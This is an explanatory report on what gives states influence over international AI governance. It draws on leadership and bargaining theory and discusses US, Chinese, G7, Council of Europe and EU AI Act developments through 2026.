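# What gives a country influence over international AI governance besides a technological lead

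## What does it mean to lead in international AI governance?

International AI governance is the set of treaties, standards, institutions and informal commitments through which states try to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is recent. A few governments took an interest about ten years ago, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew in many more, along with most multilateral organisations. No single authority oversees these efforts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that several overlapping bodies can adapt to a fast-moving technology better than one can.

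With no central authority over international AI governance, many governments say they lead or intend to. This can mean that a country's companies build the best systems or that other countries accept its rules, and governments often treat the two as the same.

### Who builds the systems

A country has a technological lead when its companies, chips and researchers produce the most capable AI systems first. Only the United States and China are in contention, and the size of the gap between them depends on how it is measured.

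The United States has a wide lead over China in computing power, which developers need in enormous amounts to train advanced models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap in ownership is even wider. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

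That last figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all the computing power there. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the world total, which Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

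Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability yet, are concentrated in the United States and China. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Companies produced more than 90% of these models, so the lead belongs primarily to firms, and to states only through their control over those firms. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in quality in March 2026, a margin that a single release can widen or erase. The gap in sales is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Anyone who argues that a technological lead brings political influence therefore needs to specify whether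 they mean a lead in the number of models, their quality or their sales.

### Where states negotiate

Governments discuss rules for AI in at least seven kinds of venue, with different founders.

- The United Nations: the Allied powers of the Second World War set it up in 1945, and its General Assembly adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024 that provides for a scientific panel on AI.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): European and North American governments founded this club of mostly rich economies in 1961, and it issued principles on AI in 2019.
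- The G7: France convened the first meeting of this group of large, rich democracies in 1975, and Japan started its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023.
- The Council of Europe: ten western European states founded this human-rights organisation, which is separate from the European Union, in 1949; it completed a binding convention on AI in 2024.
- The AI summits: the United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since.
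- Technical standards bodies: national standards institutes set up the largest of them, the International Organization for Standardization, and industry experts do much of the drafting.
- The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO): China proposed it in July 2025 and 29 states signed the founding agreement a year later, as Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reported; the number of signatories has since reached 38, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

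The founders of these venues are not consistently the top-ranked AI developers. Britain, which produced one notable model in 2025, started the summits, and an organisation whose members build few frontier systems drew up the only binding treaty on the list.

### Being ahead and having followers

Commentators noticed early that countries were competing at different things. In late 2023 an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, described the United States and China as rivals to be the technological superpower, the European Union as a regulatory superpower and the United Kingdom as an aspiring "convening power". It then named four domains in which a true leader would have to excel: innovation, use of AI at home, regulation and moral legitimacy. The list is sensible, but it mostly describes the country itself rather than its influence on others. A state could do well at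 innovation, adoption and domestic regulation without any other country taking up its rules.

Fang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* that leadership depends on a state's relation to other states. They distinguish "leading", which means being ahead, from "leadership", which means setting rules, standards and frameworks that others accept. In their athletics example, Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in history, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe won two Olympic titles at 1500 metres, then became president of World Athletics and changed how the sport runs. In their industrial example, Germany dominated the chemical industry in the nineteenth century, but its method of using highly trained chemists and small batches did not spread widely. The United States turned chemical engineering into a discipline and became the global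 leader in the sector.

The same distinction applies to followers. A follower here is a state that chooses whether to adopt, join or ignore what a would-be leader proposes. Buying or copying a product does not make a country a follower. Toyota, for example, studied Ford's assembly line closely and imported American machinery to beat American carmakers. Fang and Zhang use this point to explain why many governments restricted or banned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after the United States did, even though Huawei was ahead in 5G equipment and sold it at a good price. On their account, China was leading, but these governments were following the United States.

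Technological capability still matters. Fang and Zhang hold that a state's conduct as a leader depends on both its technological capability and its drive to lead. They claim only that capability does not turn into influence by itself.

### Young's three kinds of leadership

The political scientist Oran Young provides the most useful vocabulary for describing how a state gets others to accept a proposal. He studied how states create international regimes, the agreed rules and procedures for a field such as fisheries or the ozone layer. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young (1991) treats this as institutional bargaining, in which the parties seek a founding agreement they can all accept, often without knowing how its terms will affect them in later years. He distinguishes three forms of leadership in such bargaining.

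Structural leaders turn material resources into leverage over the other parties. The United States has the most obvious resource in AI, since Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Washington has progressively restricted China's access to advanced processors since 2022, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. These restrictions are not yet leadership in Young's sense, because nobody is bargaining over an institution. Pax Silica, an American-led grouping for trusted supply chains in minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, comes closer. India joined it in February 2026 as part of a wider technology partnership with Washington that combined membership with access to technology.

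Entrepreneurial leaders need fewer resources and more skill. They frame the issue, find a formula the parties can accept and broker support for it. Japan did this when it used its year as G7 chair to begin the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD continued the work and launched a voluntary reporting framework for AI companies at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg. Japan was able to start the process without any means of forcing American developers to report.

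Intellectual leaders supply the ideas through which negotiators understand the problem. The British government, for example, convened a panel of experts to assess what researchers know about advanced models in the International AI Safety Report. The report found that developers still understand little about how these models operate. This finding now appears in policy arguments, and Kerry and colleagues cite it to explain why AI is hard to govern. Interested parties also try to shape ideas. Young thinks that interests and ideas influence each other, but that ideas often have an independent effect.

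Young considered a fourth type, the charismatic leader familiar from domestic politics, but saw no evidence that it mattered in this kind of bargaining. He also thought that much of the real work happened through interaction between the different types of leadership. This fits AI reasonably well. Britain acted as a broker by holding the summit, the expert report gave the summit intellectual content, and the presence of the countries with the computing power gave both the summit and the report some weight.

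Applying Young's scheme to countries requires caution because he was writing about individuals, partly to "bring the individual back in" to the study of international affairs. Calling Japan an entrepreneurial leader is shorthand for what certain officials did with the backing of a G7 presidency. A change of minister or president can end such leadership even when the country's resources are unchanged.

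### What the policy documents say about Washington and Beijing

Fang and Zhang apply their framework to the United States and China using policy documents from 2016 to 2025. The American documents include the 2016 research and development plan, the first annual report on the American AI Initiative (2020), the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021), the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) and a February 2025 memorandum on restricting Chinese investment. The central Chinese document is the 2017 Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets of parity by 2020, major breakthroughs by 2025 and first place in the world by 2030. Fang and Zhang read it alongside official white papers on AI standards.

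The article presents the United States as leading through values and openness, and China as leading through construction. The United States relies on lightly regulated private companies, offers widely used open-source tools such as Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch, and works through allies, notably on the OECD principles, which more than 50 countries have adopted. It is closed towards competitors, however. In China, the state sets long-term goals and offers financing, equipment and technical standards together through the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital infrastructure abroad. The article counts more than 130 Digital Silk Road projects, and over 90 standards agreements with 52 countries by 2019. Both authors work at universities in Beijing and a Chinese state fund paid for the research, though the portrait of American policy is, if anything, generous.

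They conclude that which of the two prevails depends on which can attract and keep followers. In their account, security ties draw the European Union towards the United States, while Serbia turned to Chinese firms for affordable smart-city and surveillance systems. Singapore draws on both sides, with guidelines for companies that resemble the OECD's and surveillance technology bought from China. They describe the European Union as ahead in ethical regulation but "without followers", which is hard to reconcile with the literature on the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules abroad.

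This conclusion is partly true by definition, because if leadership means having followers, then followers decide who leads. But it also assumes that followers have a real choice. That assumption could turn out to be false, and it is harder to defend where one country holds most of the computing power and can withhold it.

The method also has limits. A strategy paper records what a government wanted, or wanted others to think it wanted, but not whether anyone abroad acted differently because of it. Strategy papers also go out of date. The article's picture of a cooperative United States rests largely on texts from before 2025. In February of that year, the United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit, and Stanford HAI describes federal policy since then as moving towards deregulation. The article also warns that a purchase is no sign of followership, yet it offers Serbia's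 purchases from Huawei as an example of followership. Serbia may well have accepted Chinese norms along with the cameras, but showing this would require separate evidence, such as a change in Serbian law or in how Serbia votes in standards bodies.

### Four tests of influence

To move from intentions to effects, one can put the same four questions to any claim of leadership.

1. Whose proposal became the text? The evidence lies in drafts, in earlier national documents and in the wording that survived.
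2. Who joined? The number of states counts, and so does the weight of those that stayed out.
3. Who changed their behaviour? A new law, a cancelled contract or a different company practice is worth more here than a signature.
4. Did the sponsor accept limits on itself? Such limits might be inspections, duties to disclose, or votes that it can lose.

A country can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. Both pass the first test and, in a formal sense, the second. But a text that a rival can readily endorse probably requires little of anyone, so it is unclear whether either passes the third. Sixty-two countries backed the Paris statement, but the two that refused, the United States and the United Kingdom, account for about 40% of global AI funding, according to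 GIGA.

The fourth test differs from the others because a state can change what other countries do without accepting any limit on itself, as it can with export controls. The test separates a common institution, whose rules bind or guide its founders too, from a set of instructions to everyone else. Passing it may also help a state pass the other three, if governments are more willing to join and comply when the sponsor has accepted limits on itself. This hypothesis can be tested against the record of earlier institutions.

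### Why credit is hard to assign

Under all four tests, a state can look influential when it has only backed something that would have happened anyway. A government that wants a reputation for leadership therefore has a reason to propose what most others already favour.

Singapore shows how hard it can be to tell whether one country followed another's lead. Fang and Zhang treat its Model AI Governance Framework as an adoption of American-led ethics, citing its closeness to the OECD principles and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But Singapore published the first edition in 2019, three years before the Blueprint, so the Blueprint cannot explain the original resemblance. It is just as likely that officials in several countries were drawing on the same expert opinion, though American influence may have shaped the later editions. The Huawei bans raise a similar doubt, because governments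 that restricted the company after an American campaign also had their own worries about Chinese surveillance. It is unclear how many would have acted without the campaign.

Young faced the same problem with the negotiations over chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. He counted one stage of the talks as an American success, but added that the scientific case had been gaining ground in Germany, which weakened the common front that Britain, France and Germany had maintained until then. Because American pressure coincided with Germany's growing acceptance of the science, the outcome alone does not show how much each contributed.

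Young notes that leaders can affect whether the parties reach an agreement, how soon they reach it and what it contains. A country can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on another. After the release of ChatGPT, for instance, the G7 would very likely have produced some statement on advanced AI in 2023 whoever held the chair. Japan's claim to influence therefore rests on the content of the Hiroshima Process and on having found an institution to continue the work after the presidency passed to Italy.

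The best evidence of leadership is a government doing something burdensome that it had earlier refused to do, soon after the proposal's sponsor pressed for it and with no other good reason apparent. Few episodes in AI diplomacy are that clear. For the rest, one has to compare dates and drafts and ask what each state would have done if the proposal had never been made.

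## How far does a technological lead give influence over the rules?

The Trump administration has argued more openly than any other government that the country with the best AI will also write the rules for it. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because the United States has legal authority over most frontier developers, and no international agreement on advanced AI can do much without those developers.

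### The American position

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the US administration's AI strategy, states in its introduction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The plan proposes that American companies export complete packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. Buyers would then build on American technology and adopt the standards that come with it. Allies that sold China products that American companies are barred from selling there would risk tariffs.

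International organisations have a smaller place in the plan. The plan criticises the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others for too often promoting burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and objects to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to push for rules that favour innovation within these bodies, and does not recommend leaving them. On export controls, it says the government should avoid relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

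By September 2026 the US tone was sharper. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", using his new name for AI, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to extracts in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He thought governments should cooperate mainly by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

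The United States has this influence even if other governments dislike its policies. They can draft any treaty they want, but they need American consent to make it binding on American companies, so Washington can set conditions or refuse.

### What the lead allows a government to do

The most direct advantage of a technological lead is legal. The leading American developers have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, so American law can apply to their decisions to train or release a model. Another government can fine a company or keep its product out of the local market, but it usually cannot stop the work. Trump told the General Assembly that the Department of Justice would rein the industry in if necessary, and that his government had already used the department "very powerfully" in this field. Canada has no comparable power. At a meeting of policy specialists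 in Ottawa in June 2026, one adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and blamed a lack of the right chips (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

A government that controls AI developers can also decide which foreigners may use their models, and on what conditions, just as it can restrict the sale of chips. The value of this power depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best available alternative.

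A third advantage is early knowledge. *America's AI Action Plan* says that because the United States leads, the dangers in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have, so it tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to evaluate those models with their developers. Officials who see a dangerous capability first can define the problem and propose the test for it, which gives them a head start in what Young calls intellectual leadership. Other governments learn about it later, from whatever the developers or Washington choose to share. A proposal by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, would reduce this advantage. In September he asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting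 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Finally, a leading country may lose little by walking away from a negotiation if it has a good outside option, which is what a state gets if the talks fail. Political scientists have studied outside options for longer than they have studied AI.

### Krasner and Gruber

Many scholars in the 1980s explained international institutions as remedies for market failure. On this view, states often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them because they lack information or cannot check whether the others comply. A well-designed institution lets them reach these agreements by providing the information and checking compliance.

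Stephen Krasner objected in his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* that this leaves out the main source of conflict. In the cases he studied, governments could usually see several workable agreements and fought over which one to adopt. He called this "life on the Pareto frontier". The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements in which no party can gain more unless another loses. Clever institutional design can bring states to the frontier, but it doesn't determine which of these agreements they adopt, which Krasner thought depended mostly on power.

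Krasner's evidence came from four areas of communications. In cross-border radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing other countries by satellite), states disagreed about basic principles and had very unequal power. No regime developed, and the stronger states have, in his words, "simply done what they pleased". States did set up regimes for allocating the radio spectrum and for international telecommunications, because even a strong state suffers if signals interfere or networks cannot connect. These regimes caused little trouble for decades, until new technologies changed what governments wanted and how much power they had, and bargaining over terms became much harder.

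Krasner also listed what a powerful state can do in such bargaining. It can decide who takes part. It can dictate the order of play, for example by moving first and leaving the others to adjust. Or it can change the payoffs with threats and rewards from other areas of policy. *America's AI Action Plan* would use a version of the last method, with tariffs as a means of winning agreement on technology.

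*Stephen Krasner* (Keohane, 2010) is a reply by Robert Keohane, who had developed much of the theory Krasner was criticizing. Keohane points out that Krasner himself conceded that his argument was "not logically inconsistent" with the analysis of market failure. They differ in emphasis, with Keohane asking why institutions exist while Krasner asks why some members benefit so much more than others. Keohane also recalls Krasner's 1976 theory that world trade is most open while a dominant state is rising. When Krasner tested it against six historical periods, it fitted three, so dominance alone was a poor predictor of open trade even in his own test.

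Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that states sometimes join institutions that leave them worse off than before because other states have "go-it-alone power", the ability to gain by cooperating among themselves. Once a few states do so, the others can no longer return to the way things were. They must either join on the founders' terms or stay outside a group that now affects them, and many join even without being threatened. Gruber's examples include Mexico, whose government, on his account, would have preferred no North American trade agreement at all. After Canada and the United States concluded one in 1988, Mexican exporters stood to lose business to Canadian ones, and Mexico asked to negotiate.

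Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join international institutions when balance-of-power theory expects them to resist. But he disagrees with Gruber's explanation of why resistance has declined and these institutions have multiplied. This disagreement matters for AI because states outside an American-led group have at least one other large country to turn to.

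### A worked example

A simple bargaining example shows how much the outcome depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if talks fail. A technological leader and a group of other states are negotiating over AI. Rule A is worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the others. Rule B is worth 2 to the leader and 4 to the others. A compromise, C, is worth 3.5 to each side. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

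Any of these rules is better than nothing for both sides, so all of them are possible. But if the leader can get 3 without an agreement, perhaps because its companies will keep selling and its own laws will deal with most of the risk, it will refuse Rule B, which gives it only 2. If instead the others can get 3 on their own, they will refuse Rule A.

A standard benchmark from the mathematician John Nash predicts that the parties will choose whichever remaining rule gives the highest product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is its payoff under the rule minus its payoff if they reach no agreement.

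| Payoff without agreement (leader, others) | Rule A (4, 2) | Rule B (2, 4) | Compromise C (3.5, 3.5) | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 | C |
| 3, 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | leader refuses | 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 | A |
| 0, 3 | others refuse | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 | B |
| 3, 3 | others refuse | leader refuses | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | C |

Improving the leader's outside option from 0 to 3 eliminates Rule B and moves the predicted outcome from the compromise to the leader's favourite, although the margin is narrow and a slightly better compromise would reverse the change. The others can do the same by improving their own outside options. If both sides can manage well alone, only the compromise is left, and neither gains much from it.

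In Gruber's mechanism, the leader gets others to accept a rule by making their alternative worse. For example, the leader goes ahead with a few allies, which gives it a payoff of 3 and lowers the payoff of those left out to −2. The leader then offers Rule D, which gives it 5 and the others −1. They would have rejected D at the start, when failing to agree left them at 0. Now they accept it because −1 is better than −2, even though they are worse off than before negotiations began.

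Negotiators cannot observe each other's payoffs, and they have reason to exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. A government's speeches at the UN are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do alone. Its conduct in particular negotiations is better evidence, and its payoff from acting alone can vary widely between issues.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019 and opened the finished convention for signature in September 2024. The United States does not belong to the organisation, but it took part in the negotiations, as did Canada, Japan and Israel.

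Early drafts of the convention applied to both public and private bodies. American negotiators, supported by several other governments, wanted to limit the binding duties to the public sector, but the European Commission resisted. Under the final text, the full obligations apply to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The United States signed on the first day, with the European Union and the United Kingdom.

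This looks like the second row of the table. If the talks had failed, American companies would have carried on under American law. European governments had more to lose, because a treaty without the United States would not have applied to the firms that build most of the leading systems. They gave up part of what they wanted in order to keep the United States in.

The US lead in AI may not explain this outcome, however. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, so American negotiators in any field can plausibly warn that a demanding text will fail at home. They could have made that argument even if the US had no frontier AI developers. The US also did not get everything it could have wanted, since parties must still do something about private companies, and governments may apply the full duties to their own firms.

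The concession also achieved little. A state that signs a treaty does not take on its full obligations until it ratifies, and the administration that took office in January 2025 rejects global governance of AI altogether. The American position changed the text for every party, including those that will ratify it, without binding the United States to all of it.

### The suspension of June 2026 and the G7

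In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) described growing tension between the allies over AI before the summit began.

The G7 leaders spent more than two hours with eleven chief executives and other prominent industry figures, and those present agreed that Western countries should work together on the most capable models to counter China. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), which draws on accounts from five people who attended, found little sign of the dispute over access at the meeting. According to BetaKit, which cites the American broadcaster CNBC, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead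 one. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business representatives only once before, in 2011.

The summit also produced a formula under which Washington would let selected states or companies use advanced models if they were "trusted partners" and agreed to conditions of use and oversight acceptable to the United States. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) presents this as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, because Washington did not want to open the models to everyone but could not shut out its allies completely.

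Gruber's theory fits this episode better than it fits the Council of Europe. Before June, allied companies could buy access to American models much as they bought other software. The suspension showed that Washington could end that access at will. Conditional access is worse for the allies than what they had but better than none, and within days they were discussing the conditions. If the allies accept the conditions, American officials will have set rules for the use of advanced AI in other countries without a treaty or a vote.

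The evidence is still thin. The executives who called for American leadership run companies that would benefit from it, and a shared fear of China could have produced the same show of unity without any suspension. A formula announced at a summit also falls far short of a government changing its law. That same week, participants at the Ottawa meeting wanted middle powers to form a coalition separate from both Washington and Beijing.

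The suspension also hurt the American strategy. *America's AI Action Plan* warns that failing to meet foreign demand for AI would be "an unforced error" that leads other countries to turn to rivals of the United States. A commentary listed on Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* page argues in its title that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Washington used one source of influence, its control of access, but weakened another, its reputation as a supplier. A buyer that has seen the government cut off a service overnight will want a second supplier, and each new alternative improves the buyer's position if it doesn't reach an agreement.

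### Washington and Beijing

American officials reject global governance, but they have been willing to negotiate with China. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Academics at China's Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. Unofficial talks had done some of the preparation. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University on AI and national security has lasted because of mutual interest rather than trust, as both governments see that AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

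The two presidents met again in Washington in late September, two days after Trump's speech at the UN. In a fact sheet, the White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. It also claimed that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), who summarised the fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

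A third commitment is even less well documented. In November, after Trump and Xi met again in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, outsiders can't tell whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike or only supervises a system that selects targets.

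| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular US–China dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September 2026 | Powers and agenda beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September 2026 | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's remarks to CNBC, November 2026 | Exact wording, scope and any means of checking |

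The outside option explains why Washington negotiates with Beijing on matters that it will not discuss at the UN. If a Chinese AI system malfunctions in a military crisis, American computing power will not protect the United States. Both countries therefore do badly on this issue without an agreement. Krasner's account of telecommunications suggests the same result, since it expects two states to work out some arrangement when even the stronger one suffers from a lack of coordination and the other has comparable power. His theory also predicts no general regime where power is very unequal and states disagree about principles, which is a fair description of the Security Council debate.

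The episode supports the view that technological strength brings influence, because China's capability made it a necessary partner. It also shows that the United States could not deal with the problem alone, despite its lead. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit that the other can verify.

### Where the lead gives less than it promises

The lead belongs to companies, which do not always want what their government wants. The day after Trump rejected international control, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for more of it. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let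 states evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. At the Ottawa meeting, one advocate said that employees of several American developers privately wanted middle powers to step in, because they did not consider their own government a reliable partner on safety. This account is second-hand, and BetaKit could not name the speaker.

The US government can overrule these companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. But stopping a release is easier than making a company argue for the official position abroad. Much of the early knowledge that is supposed to benefit the government is also held by company staff, who can brief foreign officials about it within the limits of secrecy and export law. When they do, some of the influence that comes from expertise goes to them instead of to the government.

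Rivals can also catch up, and they publish the trained parameters of models they build. Anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models, and no government can suspend access to one once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The estimate is a year old and rests on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models whose developers train with the benchmarks in mind. Still, the competition worries American companies. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a bitter dispute in the American industry in July 2026 over Kimi K3 and other open-weight models from China.

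A short lag reduces the value of controlling access without removing it. A ministry translating documents would hardly notice that its model was three months behind, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model may find that lag far too long. Threats to withhold access should therefore work best in fields such as cybersecurity, where small differences in capability matter, and worst in the everyday uses that most governments care about. Even where a large open-weight model is good enough, running it for many users takes a lot of hardware, most of it designed in the US.

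A state can also block a rule without getting its own adopted. In the example, a better outside option lets the leader refuse Rule B, but Rule A still needs the others' consent. In practice, other states have been reluctant to consent. Before the UN meetings in September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. Neither the United States nor China signed. Their absence limits what the appeal can achieve, but American opposition did not persuade the signatories to drop it. Dozens of governments had likewise signed in Paris in 2025 even though the United States refused to. At the Security Council, the French foreign minister asked for an international framework, and his British counterpart promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

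Krasner's later work on sovereignty distinguishes control from authority. Control means getting an outcome by force or compulsion. Authority means that others accept a state's right to make the rule, and so obey without constant pressure. Keohane uses this distinction to argue that power without authority takes a lot of resources to use and is hard to sustain. The United States has a good deal of control over frontier AI, but in its statements at the UN it claimed no authority over other countries, and Kratsios told them to make their own laws.

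That leaves room for competitors. China published its own plan for global AI governance within days of the American one in July 2025. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* interprets both plans as bids for legitimacy, and China's language of cooperation as a way to promote a state-led model abroad. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*) and invited other countries to join China's initiative. The Next Web (2026) observed that the G7 had not consulted developing countries about its scheme for trusted partners, while China was offering them training, technology and a place in its organisations. Even if their governments doubt China's motives, they may find that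 no one else has made them an offer.

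## Can a large market set rules for companies based elsewhere?

A government without a technological lead may still control access to customers that developers want. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants, most of them rich by world standards. The leading developers are based in the United States, so the EU has authority over them only because they sell in Europe, and in principle they could stop selling there.

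*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that this market gives the EU a large and underestimated power over other countries. The EU can spread its rules without international institutions and without asking other governments to cooperate. The usual example is now the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018 and changed how companies handle personal data well beyond Europe.

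### Obeying a rule, exporting it and copying it

In the *de facto* Brussels Effect, a company changes its product to comply with EU rules and then sells the same product in other countries, because making one version is cheaper or simpler than making two. No other government has to act. In the *de jure* Brussels Effect, a foreign government writes similar rules into its own law.

EU law also applies directly to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists separately. A Californian developer that tests a model in order to sell it in France is obeying the law of a place where it does business. The rule has spread only if the developer also sells the tested model in Brazil, or if Brazil passes a similar law.

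One reason governments copy EU rules is that local companies that already meet EU standards lobby for them, according to *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021). EU laws are also detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small civil service can copy the work of a larger one. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that the EU can promote its rules in international negotiations or make them a condition of trade.

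### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scraping facial images to build databases, and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or to manage workers. These categories depend on what a system is for.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because they can perform many tasks and other companies build products on them. The Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the serious risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties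 began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signatories can use it to show that they comply. Other developers are still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standards committees have not yet produced an official standard for these models, so the most detailed rules bind only companies that chose to sign.

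### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction must meet five conditions to regulate the world through its market. In 2021 she thought only the EU met all five. General-purpose AI fits some of these conditions better than others.

A large market can set rules for companies based elsewhere only if they can't afford to leave it. The biggest American developers all sell in Europe, to consumers and to businesses that build on their models. But a developer that is short of computing power may be able to sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere, in which case leaving Europe would cost it less than the size of the market suggests.

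**Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise and authority to write workable rules and enforce them. The EU's AI Office has the authority. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI models in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's has the power to act on the results. But Schwab and colleagues also cite an analysis by Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, which warns that the office has too few resources for its mandate and that developers could end up leading the implementation of the code.

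To change how companies behave abroad, the EU must be **willing to make strict rules**, because rules no stricter than those elsewhere would change nothing. The EU was clearly willing in 2024 but has since become less so. *The Washington Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a new Commission committed to competitiveness and simpler regulation, and European leaders calling for a pause as American policy turned against AI rules.

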